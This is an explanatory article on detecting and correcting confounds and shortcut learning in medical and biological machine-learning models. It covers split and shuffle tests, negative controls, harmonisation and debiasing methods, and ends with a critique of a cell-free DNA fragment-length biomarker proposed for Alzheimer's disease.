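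A model whose performance falls to chance when the relevant region is covered may still rely on a confound, because some confounds lie in the same region as the signal. If the contrast of the lung tissue in an X-ray revealed the hospital, for example, covering the lungs would remove the confound along with the disease. *Mask of Truth* covered different parts of medical images, compared the networks' AUROCs, and found strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays. The AUROCs showed no sign of a shortcut in retinal photographs used to detect glaucoma, but the study warns that one may still be hidden there.

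### Splitting by group and scoring inside each group

A random split leaves the link between source and label intact. Scoring the trained model separately within each hospital breaks the link, because patients there all share the same marks. A grouped split also breaks it by training a new model on some hospitals and testing it on the rest.

| Model | Random split, all patients | Inside A | Inside B | Trained at one hospital, tested at the other |
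|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks-only | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mixed | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Shadow-only | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The mixed model's fall from 0.86 to 0.70 shows that its original score depended partly on the hospital, but the remaining 0.70 shows that it also learned to use the shadow. Reporting both scores avoids discarding a useful model or overstating its performance.

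The two methods measure slightly different things. The grouped split measures what the training method can find when the confound is unavailable, because when all the scans come from A, the marks are the same on every picture and no program can learn to use them. The scores inside each hospital describe the finished model, but they can be imprecise when there are few patients. When half the data is held out for testing, hospital B contributes about ten sick patients, so its AUROC moves by 0.05 each time one of them gains or loses the shadow. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, found that having few examples of the rare combinations made choosing between models unreliable. They add that researchers seldom have group labels.

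The groups in a grouped split have to be defined at the level where the confound varies. For example, keeping each hospital on one side of the split does not control for a manufacturer that supplies several hospitals. The group is a clade for bacteria and may be an author for molecules. Khang and colleagues also recommend holding out whole laboratories, protein families and later time periods.

Fixing a lesser fault in a dataset can leave the score nearly unchanged and wrongly reassure developers that the benchmark is sound. In the brain-tumour collection, 460 of the 1,600 official test images had a near-copy in the training set. When Vangala's team removed them, the nine networks' balanced accuracy rose by 0.009 on average. However, the scans with and without tumours still came from different sources, and among the 201 test images that the team could trace to a patient, 192 had another slice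 from the same patient in training.

### Shuffling the labels inside each group

A grouped split needs enough groups to hold some out. Within-group shuffling needs only that both labels occur inside the groups. The procedure, as Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2018), in *Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health*, set it out, has five steps:

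1. Divide the data into training and test sets.
2. Shuffle the labels among the patients of each group, separately in the two sets. Hospital A still has 400 sick patients, but chance now decides which.
3. Train a new model on the shuffled training labels.
4. Score it on the shuffled test labels.
5. Repeat many times, and compare the spread of scores with the score on the true labels.

Shuffling the labels within each hospital keeps the link between hospital and label but breaks the link between label and body, so a model trained on the shuffled data can use only the hospital to predict the label. If the labels were shuffled across all 2,000 patients, both links would break and every model would score about 0.5, so the marks-only model would look like a success by comparison.

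Shuffling within each hospital gives both the marks-only and mixed models an average score of 0.79. That is the marks-only model's real score, so it has learned nothing beyond which hospital a patient came from. The mixed model's real score is 0.86. With 1,000 test patients, the shuffled scores would vary by only about 0.01, so hardly any would reach 0.86. The mixed model has therefore also learned something that distinguishes patients within a hospital.

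Chaibub Neto's team used data from a smartphone study of Parkinson's disease, in which the phones' motion sensors recorded volunteers walking. The people with the disease were mostly older than those without it. Two kinds of classifier had AUROCs above 0.81 on the true labels. When the team shuffled labels within six groups defined by age and sex, the scores centred on about 0.7. In a smaller sample with matched ages and sexes, they centred on 0.5. The age bands used to define the groups have to be narrow enough. With only two bands, the shuffled scores were much lower, because people with the disease were still considerably older than those without it inside each band, and shuffling removed the labels' link to age as well as to the disease. Four bands seemed to be enough.

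The method has also been used outside diagnosis. *Predictive modelling using neuroimaging data in the presence of confounds* shuffled labels within scanning sites to test whether brain images held real information about the variable being predicted. *Systematic interrogation of diverse Omic data* looked for features of drug targets associated with success in late clinical trials. It shuffled the success and failure labels only within classes of target, so a feature that merely identified a successful class could not pass the test.

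When a dataset contains many recordings of each person, researchers shuffle the diagnoses between people, so that all of one person's recordings still share a label. *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism* used this test after finding that a classifier could identify every child from the way the child moved. *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* found that a voice classifier's score with the real diagnoses fell in the middle of its scores with shuffled ones, so it was mostly recognising people. For a classifier based on tapping a phone screen, the real score was at the top end of the shuffled scores, which suggests that it had also learned the disease.

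A shuffled score above 0.5 is harder to interpret than it seems. The shadow-only model uses no scanner marks, yet after shuffling within hospitals it would still score about 0.54. Shadows remain more common at A, where the disease is more common, so the shadow reveals a little about the hospital and through it about the shuffled label. Chaibub Neto, Tummalacherla and colleagues (2019), in *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders*, worked this out as a criticism of the team's own earlier method. Let Y be the disease, A a confound such as age, and X a measured feature, all scaled to a variance of 1. Let θ_XY be the effect of the disease on the feature, θ_XA the effect of age on the feature and θ_AY the link between age and disease. The association between feature and disease is

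Cov(X, Y) = θ_XY + θ_XA · θ_AY

and age contributes the second term. After shuffling to labels Y* within age groups, the average association is

Cov(X, Y*) = θ_XA · θ_AY + θ_XY · θ_AY²

The extra term contains the real effect of the disease. With θ_XY = 0.5, θ_XA = 0.3 and θ_AY = 0.4, age contributes 0.12, but the shuffle gives 0.20. The two values match only when the disease has no effect on the feature. The 2018 paper's estimate that the Parkinson's classifiers would score about 0.66 without the confound has the same problem, because it relies on shuffled scores.

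*Measuring the effects of confounders in medical supervised classification problems* (2019) makes a similar criticism with a different argument. A shuffle that keeps the proportions in each group leaves many patients with their original label. At the two hospitals, 38% of the sick patients would still be labeled "sick", compared with 21% after an ordinary shuffle. The shuffled score is therefore a poor measure of how much the group contributed, though comparing it with the real score still shows whether a model has learned anything beyond group membership. *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models* (Spisak, 2022) offers an alternative test, which assumes that a model is unconfounded and checks its finished predictions against that assumption. On brain-connection data from 1,865 people, the test revealed previously unreported confounders.

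Even a model that clearly beats the shuffles may be relying on another confound, because the shuffle removes every difference between patients within a hospital, including any confound that varies there, such as the ward or the day of the scan. The mixed model would pass just as easily if the shadow came from a portable machine.

### Negative controls

A negative control is a case in which the model should find nothing. One example is a blank, a tube of pure water that a laboratory puts through the same steps as patients' samples. Suppose a laboratory processed some blanks with the cancer samples and others with the healthy ones. If a classifier gives the first set higher cancer scores, it must be responding to the processing. If it scores all the blanks alike, that is evidence only against confounds that leave a trace in water. Blanks would not reveal differences in tissue staining, for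 example.

The other kind of control keeps the samples but changes the outcome being predicted, as the Dartmouth researchers did when they predicted beer drinking from knee X-rays. Epidemiologists call such an outcome a negative control outcome. *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes* defines it as one on which the treatment has no plausible effect, so any association must come from bias.

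The test can detect a confound only if the control outcome shares that confound with the real outcome. Suppose researchers use the scans from A and B to predict whether a patient's registration number is even. Every model will score 0.5, because even numbers are as common at A as at B. Now suppose they predict whether the patient lives north of the river, which is true of 70% of patients at A and 30% at B. A model that reads scanner marks will score 0.70. Lungs can't plausibly reveal an address, so this score suggests a confound. *A Selective Review of Negative Control Methods in Epidemiology* (2020) notes more generally that a variable unrelated to everything under study gives no useful information. *Negative controls and how to use them* therefore recommends listing the suspected sources of bias, and the direction in which each should push the result, before choosing the controls.

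A failed control shows that the images contain something misleading, but a researcher still has to show that the disease model used it. The bias may also affect only the control. *Negative controls*, a paper on their pitfalls, lists measurement error and the way people entered the study among the possible causes. It adds that two opposite biases can cancel and leave the control showing no bias.

### When new data repeat the confound

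External validation, which tests a model on data from another source, exposes confounds specific to the original site but can miss those also present in the new data. Many journals and reviewers nevertheless treat it as the final proof.

Suppose referral centres everywhere tend to buy one make of scanner and screening programmes another. A team tests its marks-only model at hospitals C and D, a referral centre and a screening programme on another continent with the same rates of disease as A and B. The model scores 0.79 again, so the result replicates in new patients, but the model still cannot tell a sick patient from a healthy one within any hospital. The outside data for the COVID-19 detectors and the autism classifier both contained a confound from the original data. Scoring the model separately within each new hospital, as at A and B, would expose the problem.

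External test data sometimes come from the same source as the training data. Researchers have used a collection called SARTAJ as a second dataset to confirm results from the popular brain-tumour collection. Vangala and colleagues found that 82.9% of SARTAJ's images were already in the popular collection, which had been built partly from SARTAJ. They removed the overlap and tested the nine networks on the remaining 559 images. Balanced accuracy fell by only 0.030 on average, and some networks did better than on the original test set. This result doesn't rule out a confound, because the networks had trained on other images from SARTAJ and could have learned any mark that went with the diagnosis there.

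### When a score drops for other reasons

A drop in performance on new data is an equally uncertain sign of a shortcut, because the new patients may be harder to diagnose. If a third hospital caught the disease earlier, so that the shadow appeared in only half of its sick patients, the shadow-only model would fall from 0.70 to 0.60 even though it uses no shortcut.

The mix of cases can change accuracy even more. Khang and colleagues give an invented method that is right for 95% of easy samples and 50% of hard ones. Its accuracy is 90.5% on a test set with nine easy samples to each hard one, but 54.5% when the proportions are reversed. A better method, right for 99% of easy samples and 60% of hard ones, scores only 63.9% on the mostly hard set, below the first method's score on the mostly easy one. Measurements may also differ, as the cutoffs for disinfectant tolerance probably did, or a new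 scanner may produce images unlike any the model has seen.

One way to separate these explanations is to train a fresh model on the new hospital's own data. If it reaches only 0.60, the task is harder at that hospital. If it reaches 0.70, the original model lacked something it needed there or relied on something that did not hold there.

A performance gap between patient groups may not come from a shortcut, even when the evidence suggests one. Brown and colleagues examined a skin-disease model that was much less likely to recognise acne in older people. The evidence suggested that the model was using age as a shortcut: patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, the model encoded age strongly, and its performance differed by up to 53% per decade. But when the team raised and lowered the amount of age information in the model, the gap did not change systematically,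 so they looked for its cause elsewhere.

### How often researchers run these tests

Reviews have mostly counted how many studies used external validation, the easiest check to spot in a paper. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* (Pinto Neto and Pinho, 2026) assessed 264 studies published since 2020. The median accuracy was 95.3%, and only 20 studies (7.6%) had tested their model on an independent group or dataset. Ten of those 20 allowed a direct comparison of internal and external performance, and external performance was lower in eight of the ten. The review deliberately sampled the most cited work, so the rate of external validation may differ in the rest of the field.

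Young, Gates and colleagues (2025), in *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis*, found that 15.9% of 44 studies used external validation and 79.5% did not control for confounders. The share of studies at high risk of leakage fell from 66.7% in 2016–2019 to 9.5% in 2022–2023, though the earlier figure rests on three studies. Even among the 27 studies that had clearly kept each person's data on one side of the split, only 18.5% used external validation.

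External testing seems no more common in studies that publish attribution maps. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* reviewed 61 studies that explained their models' decisions, and two of them had tested the model on data from another institution. In radiology, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* looked for studies from 2022 to 2025 that reported both internal and external results, and found six that met its criteria.

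The evidence on the remaining tests is little more than expert opinion. Khang and colleagues write that essential sanity checks, including negative controls, are often missing from computational biology, but they give no count. Lack of time or computing power can hardly explain these omissions, since Vangala's file-property baseline took minutes and needed no specialised hardware.

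## Removing a confound and confirming what remains

Once a test exposes a confound, researchers can collect better data, adjust the existing data, or change how the model trains. Collecting better data is the most reliable option because the other two need some samples that don't follow the usual association between the confound and the label.

### Designing the study

A laboratory can prevent many batch effects by choosing which samples to process together. Suppose it has 100 cancer samples and 100 healthy ones and can process 50 a day. If technicians shuffle all 200 together, each day's batch will usually contain between 19 and 31 cancer samples. If they instead shuffle the two kinds separately and process 25 of each every day, the day will not correlate with the diagnosis. The second method matters most in small studies. With six samples of each kind in two batches of six, a simple shuffle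 produces a split of five to one or worse about 8% of the time.

Randomising the laboratory work cannot undo differences that arose earlier. Pollard, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Circulating neuron-derived cfDNA for blood-based detection of Alzheimer’s and other neurodegenerative conditions*, looked for DNA from nerve cells in blood samples bought from a commercial supplier. They randomly distributed samples from patients and healthy controls across the sequencing runs, so that no run contained only one group. The healthy samples came from five known sites, but the team could not find out where the patients' samples were collected. If the sites handled blood differently, the randomisation would not have removed that difference, and the team could not test for it without those records.

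Each site should therefore supply both cases and controls, in the same proportion. At the invented hospitals A and B, a researcher could keep all 420 sick patients and pick one healthy patient from the same hospital for each. The matched set has 400 of each at A and 20 of each at B, and the AUROC of a model that uses only the hospital falls from 0.79 to 0.5. This leaves out 1,160 healthy patients, and B still has too few sick patients to show how well a model works there. Matching also balances only what the researcher matched on, so the sick patients at A might still have more portable scans than the healthy ones. Taking samples before anyone knows the diagnosis is safer, because staff then cannot treat the two groups differently.

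### When biology and batch coincide

The cancer microbiome analysis assumed that a measurement is the sum of a disease effect β, a batch effect γ, an average μ and noise. If every sick patient was in one batch and every healthy patient in another, the indicators for disease and batch are the same number d, and the equation becomes

measured value = μ + (β + γ)·d + noise

The data determine only β + γ, the sum of the disease and batch effects. Suppose cancer samples processed in March measure 2 units higher than healthy samples processed in June. The disease may have added 2 and the batch nothing, or the reverse, or the disease may have added 5 while the batch subtracted 3. All three explanations fit the data equally well. Collecting more samples in the same way would measure the total difference more precisely, but would not show how much of it came from the disease. A correction program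 will still produce a table, but it has to assume how to split the difference between disease and batch. If it removes the difference between batches, it also removes any effect of the cancer, and if an analyst tells it to preserve the difference between diagnoses, it also preserves the batch effect.

When disease and batch partly overlap, the variance of the estimated disease effect is 1/(1 − r²) times what it would be in a balanced study, where r is the correlation between disease and batch.

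| Correlation between disease and batch | Variance, relative to a balanced study | Balanced samples that 1,000 samples are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 750 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 190 |
| 0.98 | 25 | 40 |
| 1 | infinite | 0 |

Only new information can separate two effects that coincide completely. The laboratory could thaw ten of the March samples and process them again in June. Because the tissue is the same, any change in the measurements estimates γ, and subtracting that estimate gives one for β. Reprocessing would not help if different clinics had collected the two groups, because it repeats only the laboratory steps. The bias models for DNA-cutting enzymes also depend on new information, since they estimate the enzyme's preference from DNA where the biological signal is mostly absent.

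### Harmonising batches

ComBat, a common program for adjusting measurements, was designed by Evan Johnson, Cheng Li and Ariel Rabinovic in 2007 for data on gene activity. Researchers now use it on brain scans as well. It assumes that a batch shifts each measurement and stretches or squeezes its scatter:

Y_ijg = α_g + X_j·β_g + γ_ig + δ_ig·ε_ijg

Y_ijg is measurement g, such as the activity of one gene, in sample j of batch i. The gene's overall average is α_g, and X_j·β_g is the effect of characteristics that the analyst wants to keep, such as diagnosis. The batch contributes the shift γ_ig and the stretch δ_ig, and ε_ijg is noise. The program estimates these quantities and reverses the batch's part:

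corrected Y_ijg = (Y_ijg − α̂_g − X_j·β̂_g − γ*_ig) / δ*_ig + α̂_g + X_j·β̂_g

The stars mark estimates that borrow strength from other genes. In a small batch, one gene's shift is hard to measure, so ComBat pulls it towards the average shift of all the genes in that batch. For a batch of n samples,

γ* = (n·τ²·γ̂ + σ²·γ̄) / (n·τ² + σ²)

where γ̂ is the gene's own estimate, γ̄ the average over genes, τ² the variance of the shifts between genes and σ² the variance of the noise. With τ² = 1, σ² = 5, γ̂ = 3 and γ̄ = 1, the program uses 2 when the batch has five samples and 2.8 when it has 50.

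ComBat can create a batch effect where there was none. Suppose a blood protein reads 1 in every sick patient and 0 in every healthy one, at both hospitals. If 40% of patients at A are sick and 2% at B, the averages are 0.40 and 0.02. An analyst who leaves the diagnosis out of the covariates X treats that gap as a batch effect. Subtracting each hospital's average then gives healthy patients a value of −0.40 at A and −0.02 at B, so the corrected protein level now identifies the hospital. Including the diagnosis in X avoids this, but then the correction uses the diagnosis that a model will later have to predict, and it cannot be applied to a new patient whose diagnosis is unknown. If disease and batch are strongly correlated, errors in the estimated shifts can also leave a false signal, as critics of the cancer microbiome study argued.

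The correction also adjusts only the average and spread of each measurement, so a network can still recognise a batch by how the measurements vary together.

### Reweighting the groups

The remaining methods change the model. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all patients, so a small group has little effect on the result. A model that relies only on scanner marks is wrong about all 20 sick patients at B and all 600 healthy patients at A, an overall error of 31%. A model that relies only on the shadow is wrong about 30% of patients in every group. The overall errors are nearly equal, even though the marks-only model is wrong about every patient in two of the four groups.

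Distributionally robust optimisation trains for the worst case in a set of possible populations. In the version called Group DRO, each combination of label and confound is one group g, and training looks for the model that minimises

max over g of (average loss in group g)

By this rule the shadow-only model is much better, because its worst-group error is 30% and the other model's is 100%. In practice the algorithm updates the model on all groups at once and gives more weight to those with larger past losses.

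Group DRO can fail with a large network, which can memorise the 20 sick patients at B, reach zero training error in every group, and still rely on the marks for everyone else. Delzer and Bender, whose reproducibility study compares several such methods, explain that Group DRO therefore needs strong penalties on large weights and early stopping. It also needs a group label for every training sample, so it can correct only a confound that somebody has already identified.

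A related method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), takes less computation because it keeps the trained network and retrains only the last layer, on a set in which all groups are the same size. It assumes that the earlier layers have learned to detect the shadow as well as the marks, and that the last layer just gives the marks too much weight. The smallest group limits the size of the balanced set, which for hospitals A and B is 20 patients from each of the four groups, or 80 in all.

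### Training against the site label

Adversarial training tries to erase the hospital from the network's internal representation. A second, smaller network tries to predict the hospital from that representation while the first predicts the disease. The small network trains to lower its own error, and the layers that produce the representation train to minimise

L = L_disease − λ·L_hospital

where each L is an error and λ sets how strongly the training works against the hospital prediction. Brown's team used the same reversal to reduce the amount of age information in chest X-ray networks.

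The method can remove signs of the disease along with signs of the hospital. Shadows are more common at A, where more patients are sick, so a large λ pushes the network to ignore the shadows. Showing the small network only healthy patients solves this, but it requires healthy patients from both hospitals, which the early COVID-19 datasets lacked.

Before trusting the result, a researcher should freeze the representation and train a new, stronger classifier to predict the hospital from it, because the small network may have been too weak to do so.

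### Pruning and projection

Another approach removes the parts of the network that respond to the confound. In one form of pruning, an expert checks which features the network relies on in a set of clean examples, and the researcher then weakens or removes the units that contribute little to the predictions on those examples. This removes a unit that responds only to a photographer's tag and leaves the predictions on clean pictures the same. Pruning misses a confound that is present in every example, such as the contrast of lung tissue. It can also remove a unit that detects a rare form of disease if the clean set contains no such case.

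Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) removes a direction instead of a unit. A network describes an image by a list of numbers a. The researcher compares images with and without the confound, within one class so that the real signal does not interfere, and finds the direction v in which the confound moves the list. With v scaled to length 1 and z the average list for clean images, the projection version replaces a with

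a′ = a − v·[v·(a − z)]

If a = (5, 3), v = (1, 0) and z = (1, 2), the result is (1, 3). The first number changes to the clean value and the second stays the same. The method changes every image, including clean ones, and makes the prediction worse if the disease moves the list in a similar direction. A second version retrains the network with a penalty on the square of its sensitivity to v, without changing the list. Both versions need at least one class that contains images with and without the confound.

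### Generating counterexamples

Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, add the missing cases to the training data. Their method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), works as follows:

1. For each training picture, an image generator makes a small, realistic change that switches the classifier's answer.
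2. A teacher, usually an expert, judges whether the altered picture really belongs to the new class.
3. If it doesn't, the generator changed only a confound, and the picture joins the training data with its original label.
4. The classifier trains again on the enlarged set.

Bender and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier for blond hair trained on very few blond men. When the generator alters a picture of a blond woman until the classifier labels it "not blond", it sometimes produces a blond man. The teacher still labels the hair blond, so the picture adds an example of a blond man to the data. The share of altered pictures that the teacher accepts, which they call feedback accuracy, also helps decide which version of the classifier to keep. Ordinary validation accuracy is a poor guide because the validation data usually contain the same confound.

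This method can work even when the confound and the label coincide completely, because the teacher supplies information that the data lack. But the need for a teacher limits its use in discovery, because no one can reject a false counterexample when the right answer is unknown. A pathologist can tell whether an altered picture still shows a tumour, but nobody can look at an altered slide and tell whether the tumour still carries a particular mutation.

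### How the corrections compare

Delzer and Bender tested five methods on five datasets, using the same flawed networks as a starting point for each.

| Dataset | What the network had to tell apart | Confound |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Dark and bright squares | Brightness of the background |
| Smiling | Celebrities smiling or not | Opacity of an added watermark |
| Blond | Blond celebrities and others | Sex |
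| Camelyon17 | Healthy tissue and spread breast cancer | Hospital, visible in the colour |
| Follicles | Early and growing egg follicles | Size of the follicle |

Each dataset except Follicles had 800 training and 200 validation pictures. In the symmetric version, the confound took one value in 98% of one class and the opposite value in 98% of the other, which left two rare groups, each with eight training and two validation pictures. The asymmetric version had only one rare group. Follicles kept its natural imbalance, with 1,507 pictures in all.

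The table shows the uncorrected network's accuracy on test images, averaged over the four combinations of class and confound, and how many percentage points each method added. Every method that needed group labels used the true labels. A network that relied only on the confound would score about 50% on the symmetric sets.

| Dataset | Uncorrected accuracy (%) | CFKD | ClArC, penalty | ClArC, projection | Group DRO | DFR |
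|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | +43.4 | +28.5 | +27.5 | +10.2 | +1.0 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | +23.4 | +24.3 | +17.1 | +9.0 | +5.8 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | +28.3 | +17.4 | +14.6 | +5.0 | +6.2 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | +27.2 | +21.1 | +6.2 | +4.6 | −1.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | +6.4 | +1.8 | +1.7 | +0.3 | +0.4 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | +11.0 | +2.4 | +0.9 | +1.0 | +0.7 |
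| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | +23.4 | +26.0 | +16.8 | +17.3 | +7.9 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 0.0 | −0.3 | +6.1 | +5.6 | +6.4 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | +11.4 | +7.3 | +4.1 | +6.7 | +10.2 |

The uncorrected network for the symmetric Camelyon17 set scored 99% on its validation images, which shared the confound, so its developers would have had no warning of the problem.

CFKD, which Bender helped to invent, had the highest score in six of the nine comparisons. Its teacher in these experiments was a second network that had learned the task without the confound by training on balanced data. In the only dataset where the confound was a hospital, CFKD came second in one version, and in the other its accuracy in the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%.

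DFR probably did worse than it could have. Its inventors recommend retraining the last layer on data not used to train the network, but Delzer and Bender reused training pictures so that no method had extra data. For every dataset except Follicles, this left only 32 pictures for retraining, and most of the networks already classified all of them correctly, so there was little to correct.

In real projects, nobody has the true group labels. The study tried to infer them by clustering relevance maps, the technique that had exposed the photographer's tag on the horse pictures. This worked almost perfectly for Squares, the simplest dataset. For the symmetric Smiling set, only 20% of the pictures it assigned to one of the rare groups belonged there, and for Blond it gave no usable labels. In Camelyon17, it sometimes grouped the pictures by a black bar that partly covered a few of them, an artifact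 the researchers had not been looking for. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so the researchers mostly drew the clusters by hand, already knowing which confound to look for.

With the clustered labels, the penalty version of ClArC scored 68.8% on Follicles, worse than the uncorrected 72.5%. On the symmetric Squares set, its score rose from 79.6% to 86.8%, although the clustered labels were nearly identical to the true ones. Part of the difference between methods is therefore due to chance. With two validation pictures in a rare group, a single picture changes that group's accuracy by 50 percentage points. The researchers used the average of these group accuracies to choose which version of the network to keep for every method except CFKD, for which they used feedback accuracy.

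### From a surviving pattern to a finding

A corrected model can still rely on a confound that nobody listed, so a pattern that survives correction is a candidate for further work. Researchers can strengthen the case by proposing a mechanism before testing it, with enough detail to predict something besides the label. For example, if a gene protects bacteria by making a pump, the pump should be present and working in the resistant strains. There would be no reason to expect this if the gene were only a marker of lineage.

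New data are most useful when they come from different patients and also differ in the suspected confound. If a pattern was found with one enzyme or one scanner, a good test is to look for it with a method that works on a different principle, because a second dataset collected the same way may repeat the same error.

The strongest evidence comes from changing the proposed cause and watching the result. In the example of the eight bacteria, a mixed-effect model could not distinguish the resistance gene r from the harmless variant h, because they occurred in exactly the same strains. A biologist could distinguish them by deleting r from one resistant strain and reversing h in another. Only the first strain should become susceptible.

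An intervention has to act on the thing the claim is about. Pasting a photographer's tag onto a picture of a car made a classifier label it a horse, which showed that the classifier used the tag but gave no evidence about horses. Editing the DNA of living yeast moved a nucleosome, which is evidence about yeast. Researchers can also intervene on the suspected confound, for example by processing the same blood in two ways. This is often easier than changing the disease itself, as with a recent claim about Alzheimer's.

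### DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease

Dying cells release short pieces of DNA, known as cell-free DNA, into the blood. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (January 2026) proposes that the lengths of these pieces can help detect Alzheimer's disease. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, analyzed Pleiades, a model built by its partner, the biotechnology company Prima Mente. Pleiades learned from human DNA sequences and from methylation, chemical marks on DNA that differ between kinds of cell (*Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades*).

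Prima Mente trained a classifier on top of Pleiades using blood samples from an Oxford University study of 81 people, about half of whom had Alzheimer's. Goodfire broke the model's internal representation into features with a sparse autoencoder and used gradients to find the ones that influenced the classifier. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length, although the team had expected methylation to dominate.

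The team then built a simple model from quantities that any laboratory can measure. They calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, 2,478 in all, and kept the 11 selected in at least 90 of 100 random resamplings of the training data. They tested a weighted sum of these 11 on 25 people from a separate group called OPTIMA, and did the same with measures of methylation and of which cells the DNA came from.

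| Measures used | AUROC in OPTIMA | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cells of origin | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The simple model is better evidence than the autoencoder features alone, because it shows that length predicts the diagnosis without Pleiades. But the intervals for length and methylation overlap widely, so 25 people are too few to establish that length is the better predictor.

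Blood handling also affects fragment length. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond*, warn that the type of tube and the delay before a laboratory separates the plasma (the liquid part of blood) can change the lengths. During a delay, white blood cells burst and add their own DNA. *Evaluation of pre-analytical factors affecting plasma DNA analysis* found that fragment size varied significantly among seven extraction kits. In 219 clinical samples, fragments from immediately processed blood were shorter than those from archived plasma. Three collection protocols gave similar lengths in 23 healthy volunteers, so not every difference in handling matters. But if staff had processed one group's samples faster or stored them for less time, that group could have had an excess of short fragments that looked biological.

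Goodfire reports that the patients and healthy people in the Oxford data were similar in age and sex, and that the OPTIMA group differed in age, method of diagnosis and any effects of collection or sequencing. To reduce batch effects, the team replaced each measure with its rank among the 354 regions in the same person. Ranking removes a shift that affects all regions equally, but an uneven shift can still change the order. If three regions have average lengths of 160, 164 and 168 bases and storage adds 6 to each, their order is unchanged. If storage adds 11 to the first and 2 to the others, the first region moves from shortest to longest. Bursting white cells could cause an uneven shift, since different kinds of cell pack their DNA differently.

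The team also applied its final classifier to people with and without Parkinson's disease, where it scored 0.51. This suggests the pattern isn't a general sign of brain disease. It would rule out sample handling as the explanation only if handling differed between Parkinson's patients and their controls in the same way as in the Alzheimer's samples. The published description doesn't compare tube type, processing delay, storage time or collection site between the Alzheimer's patients and their controls. Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length may predict the disease because it tracks the pathology or because it correlates with a confound. The news outlet GEN was less careful and wrote that Pleiades had demonstrated the patterns' value as a new class of biomarker.

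Other studies do not settle the question. *Advancing Personalized Medicine in Alzheimer's Disease* measured a median fragment length of 167 bases in 35 patients and 165 in 35 controls, a difference that chance could easily explain. This is evidence against a large change across all cell-free DNA, but the 11 selected measures concern particular regions, which could differ without changing the overall median. The review *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Alzheimer's Disease Genetic Research* describes an earlier comparison that did find notable differences in fragmentation between patients and controls. That finding weakens the claim to novelty, and it does little to identify the cause if the samples had the same handling problem. Goodfire said in January that validation in larger groups was under way, but no results or published critiques seem to have appeared since.

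A simple first check would be to draw several tubes of blood from each volunteer, process one immediately, and leave the others standing for different times or freeze and thaw them. If the classifier's score differed as much between tubes from the same person as it does between patients and controls, handling, the most obvious confound, could explain the result. If the score hardly changed, that explanation would be much less likely.

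The deciding check is a study in which memory clinics use one protocol to take blood from everyone with suspected dementia before diagnosis, and a laboratory processes the samples in mixed batches. The researchers would fix the 11 measures and their weights in advance and calculate the AUROC separately within each clinic. With 300 people who turned out to have Alzheimer's and 300 who did not, an AUROC of 0.78 would have a confidence interval of roughly 0.74 to 0.82. According to GEN, Prima Mente already uses Pleiades in SANDBOX, a study of patients with suspected neurodegenerative disease at 15 British sites, so suitable samples may exist.

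Success there would establish a useful test but would not explain why the fragments differ. If dying nerve cells are the reason, the extra short fragments should carry the methylation pattern of nerve cells, and a treatment that slows the loss of those cells should reduce the number of extra fragments.
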